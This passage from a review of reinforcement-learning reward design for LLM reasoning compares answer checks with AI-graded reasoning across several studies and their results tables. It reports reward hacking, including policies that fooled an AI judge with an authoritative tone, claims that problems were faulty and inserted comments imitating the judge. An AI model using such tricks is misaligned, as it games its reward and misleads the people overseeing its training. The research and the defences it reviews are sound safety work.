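No run removes only the reasoning grades, and none ranks the wrong answers while keeping everything else the same. All of the benefit could therefore come from the answer check.

The team did run one ablation, an experiment that removes a single component. It leaves out the safety data:

| Training | C-Eval | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average | Toxic responses |
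|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 47.24 | 53.93 | 56.55 | 30.48 | 47.05 | 0.61% |
| Hybrid | 47.02 | 55.06 | 56.25 | 31.70 | 47.51 | 0.31% |
| Hybrid, no safety data | 47.76 | 54.49 | 57.24 | 31.70 | 47.80 | 0.61% |

The benchmark average was slightly higher without the safety data, so the safety data didn't cause the benchmark advantage. However, it halved the lowest rate of toxic responses.

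These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, and the differences are small. The starting policy averaged 47.26, so even the best hybrid checkpoint was only about half a point better. The gap between basic and hybrid labelling on HumanEval is two problems out of 164. Hybrid labelling mainly delayed the decline, which is useful to a developer who doesn't know when to stop training.

With longer training, benchmark scores fell under both methods while the reward kept rising. This is known as *reward hacking*, or over-optimisation, in which the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Li and colleagues attribute this to the labeller's limits, which carry over to the reward model.

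### Rewarding sound reasoning directly

Later experiments show the effect of the reasoning grades more clearly because they compare training with and without them. FAPO, a method by Ding and colleagues, uses the same order of responses as HRLAIF but applies it directly to the policy, without a reward model trained on comparisons.

Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO on about 17,000 maths problems, using eight responses per problem and the 4B judge described earlier. As before, right answers earned 1 if the reasoning was sound and 0 if it was flawed ("flawed positives"), and wrong answers earned −1. In the baseline, every right answer earned 1.

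Because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, a reward of 0 can encourage or discourage a flawed positive, depending on the rest of the group:

| Group of eight | Reward | Push on sound | Push on flawed | Push on wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | Answer only | 1.29 | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| | FAPO | 2.12 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | Answer only | 0.38 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
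| | FAPO | 0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

The average reward in a FAPO group is the share of sound responses minus the share of wrong ones. Training therefore encourages flawed positives while wrong responses outnumber sound ones, and automatically switches to discouraging them once sound responses are more common than wrong ones.

Ding and colleagues chose this design because they had found that flawed positives help early in training and hinder it later. When they trained the 7B model on answers alone, its accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of its right answers came from flawed solutions throughout training. When they instead gave flawed positives the same −1 reward as wrong answers, the policy improved more slowly at first but ended up considerably better. Flawed positives probably help early because a weak policy produces few sound solutions, and it can still learn something from a flawed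 solution that reaches the right answer.

Their tuning results suggest that the early help isn't worth very much, though. With the 7B model, they varied the reward for a flawed positive:

| Reward for a flawed positive | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 (answer only) | 32.1 |
| 1/3 | 34.6 |
| 0 (the default) | 36.8 |
| −1/3 | 39.6 |

The paper's printed penalties don't match its formula, so the rewards here are calculated from the switching points it gives. The harshest setting, a reward of −1/3 for flawed positives, did best. At that setting, training discourages flawed positives as soon as there are half as many sound responses as wrong ones. A flawed positive still earns more reward than a wrong answer, as in HRLAIF, but by a smaller margin.

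The 32B model improved on every test:

| Test | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share, answer only | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |
| AMC | 85.0% | 91.6% | | |
| MATH | 72.8% | 74.6% | | |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 28.6% | 33.6% | | |

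The improvement looks larger if you count only right answers with sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, such answers rose from about 33% of all responses to 39%. On GPQA-Diamond, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning barely changed, perhaps because the questions are multiple choice.

The flaw rates come from Qwen3-32B, which also supplied the judge's training labels, so the FAPO policy may partly have learned to avoid answers that model would label as flawed. A manual check of 60 correct answers from each policy also found fewer flawed ones from FAPO (9) than from the baseline (15), though the sample is small. FAPO added less than 20% to the training time, and using a weaker judge produced a weaker policy.

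#### A test on programming

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, apply nearly the same order to programming. They first released the method as Posterior-GRPO and now call it Consistency-Gated GRPO. A program that passes all its tests earns 1 point plus a score from 0 to 1 for the reasoning that led to it. A program that fails earns nothing for its reasoning, however good the reasoning is. (Both also get a point for using the right format.)

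The reasoning score comes from a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. To make the comparisons, Fan and colleagues had a 32B Qwen model write out its reasoning for a problem, then improve it or add subtle flaws. They ranked the improved version above the original and the original above the flawed version. These labels don't rely on a judge's verdict because they follow from the instructions the model was given.

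The original 7B model averaged 50.4% across several programming benchmarks. Training on test results alone raised the average to 54.9%, and adding the reasoning score raised it to 58.5%. Using the same reward model on maths raised the average from 48.0% to 51.5%, partly because the model solved two more problems on AIME 2024, which has only 30.

They then removed the condition that a program must pass before its reasoning counts. Here is what that does to four programs, leaving out the format point:

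| Tests | Reasoning score | Reward with the condition | Reward without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Passes | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Fails | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Fails | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Removing the condition only makes the rewards of failing programs depend on their reasoning, and a failing program still can't outrank a passing one. This experiment is therefore the closest available test of HRLAIF's decision not to rank wrong answers, and the result supports that decision. Without the condition, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps while performance stagnated, whereas with it the score grew slowly and performance kept improving.

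This seems to contradict Tao and colleagues' HERO, where ranking wrong answers helped. The size of the rewards probably explains the difference. HERO keeps the rewards for wrong answers within a narrow range, so a policy gains little by improving answers that are still wrong. Without Fan and colleagues' condition, a failing program with excellent reasoning can get almost as much reward as a passing one with poor reasoning. Ranking wrong answers may be safe only when the differences in reward are small.

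Fan and colleagues also built a test of 219 pairs, each with sound and flawed reasoning about the same programming problem. GPT-3.5 picked the sound reasoning 50.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Their own 7B reward model scored 62.6%, and DeepSeek-V3, the best model they tested, scored 66.9%. School maths is easier to check than these problems, but the result is another reason to doubt that GPT-3.5's reasoning grades contributed much to HRLAIF. It's encouraging that a reward model with the 7B model's accuracy could still improve a policy when the answer check limited what it could reward.

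#### Rubrics for each problem

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* replaces the answer reward with a reasoning score from 0 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a list of criteria for each problem, and a 4B reward model grades responses against it. The criteria are specific, such as whether a solution rules out division by zero.

On AIME 2024, the team gave two versions of a 4B policy 1,024 attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt had both the right answer and sound reasoning. The version trained on answers alone solved 26.7% of the problems, and the one trained on rubrics solved 62.6%. "Miracle steps", which reach the right result without a valid derivation, fell from 175 to 50. Harmless slips rose from 67 to 118, which the team attributes to the policy writing out more of its working.

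Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the reward model's training data and judged the final solutions, so its standards may account for part of the gain. However, the team compared Gemini's verdicts with people's and found no bias towards their policy. Of the responses that the reward model scored 10 out of 10, 17.6% were flawed.

The same team found evidence that miracle steps may come from a model recalling answers it saw in pretraining. When the model had to answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems where it had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% for other kinds of flawed positive. Rewarding only the final answer reinforces such recall.

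*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* grades each step separately and outperformed its reinforcement learning baselines on six benchmarks. In the responses it examined that had right answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong. A single reward for the whole response would have reinforced those steps too.

### Whether rewarding answers is enough

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that a reward for right answers already improves reasoning, without anyone grading it. Their argument is short. Let *p* be the share of responses with sound reasoning, *a* the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and *b* the chance that unsound reasoning does. With a large group of responses, the average push under GRPO is

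- (1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) / σ on sound responses
- −*p*(*a* − *b*) / σ on unsound ones,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as *a* is greater than *b*, training makes sound reasoning more common.

If *p* is 0.4, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.2, the average push is 0.84 on sound responses and −0.56 on unsound ones.

But the second figure averages over all unsound responses, most of which end in wrong answers. An unsound response that reaches the right answer gets a push of 1.04, the same as a sound response that does. Answer-only training therefore discourages unsound reasoning on average but encourages it when the answer is right, so the theorem is compatible with Ding and colleagues' complaint about flawed positives.

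The share of flawed reasoning among right answers can still fall, but only indirectly. If the training problems ask for tips on many different bills, the rule "divide the percentage by 4" usually gives wrong answers, so training discourages it. If every bill is 25 dollars, the rule always gives the right answer (*b* is 1), so training does not discourage it. Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail in this way and suggest that human feedback or examples from other models may then be necessary.

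Their experiments give some support to both sides. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on answers alone, counting an attempt as successful only if the answer and the reasoning were both right. The trained version did better on AIME 2024 and 2025 however many attempts they allowed, up to 1,024. When only the answer had to be right, the original model caught up as the number of attempts grew, because it had more chances to get the answer by luck. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on a set with many physics problems.

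Wen and colleagues also repeated the training themselves and tracked how the reasoning changed. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose steadily from the first steps. After 180 steps, the policy got nearly every easy training question right, but a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning. They describe progress on this measure as slow and call for methods that reward correct reasoning more directly.

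Wen and colleagues saw the share of flawed reasoning fall during training, while Ding and colleagues saw it stay at about 30%. They used different models, problems and AI judges, any of which could explain the difference. In FAPO's 32B comparison, both policies had the same answer check, and the one whose reasoning was also graded had fewer flaws on all three tests where the team measured them. Answer rewards probably improve reasoning, and grading the reasoning as well probably speeds this up.

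### What a policy can exploit

A reasoning grade is much easier to exploit than an answer check. If code compares the final answer with 28.75, the policy has to produce 28.75. It can do that by luck or from memory, but confident writing won't help. An AI grading the reasoning usually has no such fixed standard, so the policy can get a higher grade either by reasoning better or by making bad reasoning look good.

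Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that dedicated checkers for reasoning tasks were the most resistant to reward hacking. An AI reward model given the true answer for comparison came next, and one given only a model's best responses came last.

Giving an AI judge a reference answer, as HRLAIF's mathematics prompt did with GPT-3.5, doesn't always stop it from accepting wrong answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) notes that AI judges with a reference have accepted a lone opening bracket, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. Models can also exploit checks done by code. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models that satisfy a checker's criteria on logic tasks without doing the reasoning the tasks were meant to require.

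#### Persuading the judge

The most detailed evidence on persuasion comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had no reference answer. It judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the fraction of times it accepted the final answer. The team used the correct answers only for evaluation.

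The policy's accuracy on new maths problems rose to a peak of 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. The policy had learned to write in an authoritative tone, rely on mathematical shortcuts and declare problems faulty. It also inserted comments that imitated the judge or a reviewer. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its responses did this, and by 60% nearly all did.

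The judge's weights never changed, but its checking became more superficial. Its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it often repeated the policy's steps and accepted unjustified claims.

This judge ruled on final answers rather than grading reasoning, so the experiment applies to HRLAIF only by analogy. The analogy is close, though, because the judge had only the written solution to go on, as does a grader of reasoning without a worked solution to compare against. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) likewise reports that AI judges for maths are easy to exploit unless they have been trained for the task.

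Two of Kenton and colleagues' failed remedies are especially relevant. In one, the judge saw two solutions and picked the better one, as labellers do in HRLAIF. The policy exploited this judge faster, because the judge's choice depended on things other than correctness. In the other, the policy had to write its work in short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, so this format evidently doesn't guarantee that the judge checks the work carefully.

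They also found that tricks for persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. They attribute this to the judge's weaknesses being much the same on every question, while each problem needs its own mathematics. A few exploitable prompts could therefore do a lot of damage.

Results improved when a second copy of the policy acted as a critic, arguing against each solution before the judge decided and earning whatever share of the reward the first copy lost. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained on the true answers, and accuracy stayed high for much longer. The critic needed a word limit because, without one, it won nearly every time by writing at length.

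Using judges that reason before deciding may also help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against judges that didn't reason first showed severe reward hacking, while policies trained against reasoning judges kept improving according to a stronger judge. That stronger judge was also an AI, so the policies may have found arguments that both judges overrate.

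#### Limiting the damage

Checking the answer first limits what the policy can gain by persuading the judge. Under FAPO, a wrong answer earns −1 however convincing it is. If the policy learned to fool the judge completely, every right answer would earn 1, and training would reward only the answer. The reasoning grades would then be useless, but they wouldn't push the policy towards wrong answers.

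HRLAIF doesn't have this protection during reinforcement learning because it uses the reference answer only for labelling. The reward model then scores each new response without the reference, so a wrong response that resembles the right ones in the training data can score well. This fits the decline that Li and colleagues saw in longer training, when the reward kept rising as benchmark scores fell.

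When reference answers exist, developers can avoid the problem by also checking each new response's answer during reinforcement learning and using the reward model only to choose among responses with correct answers.
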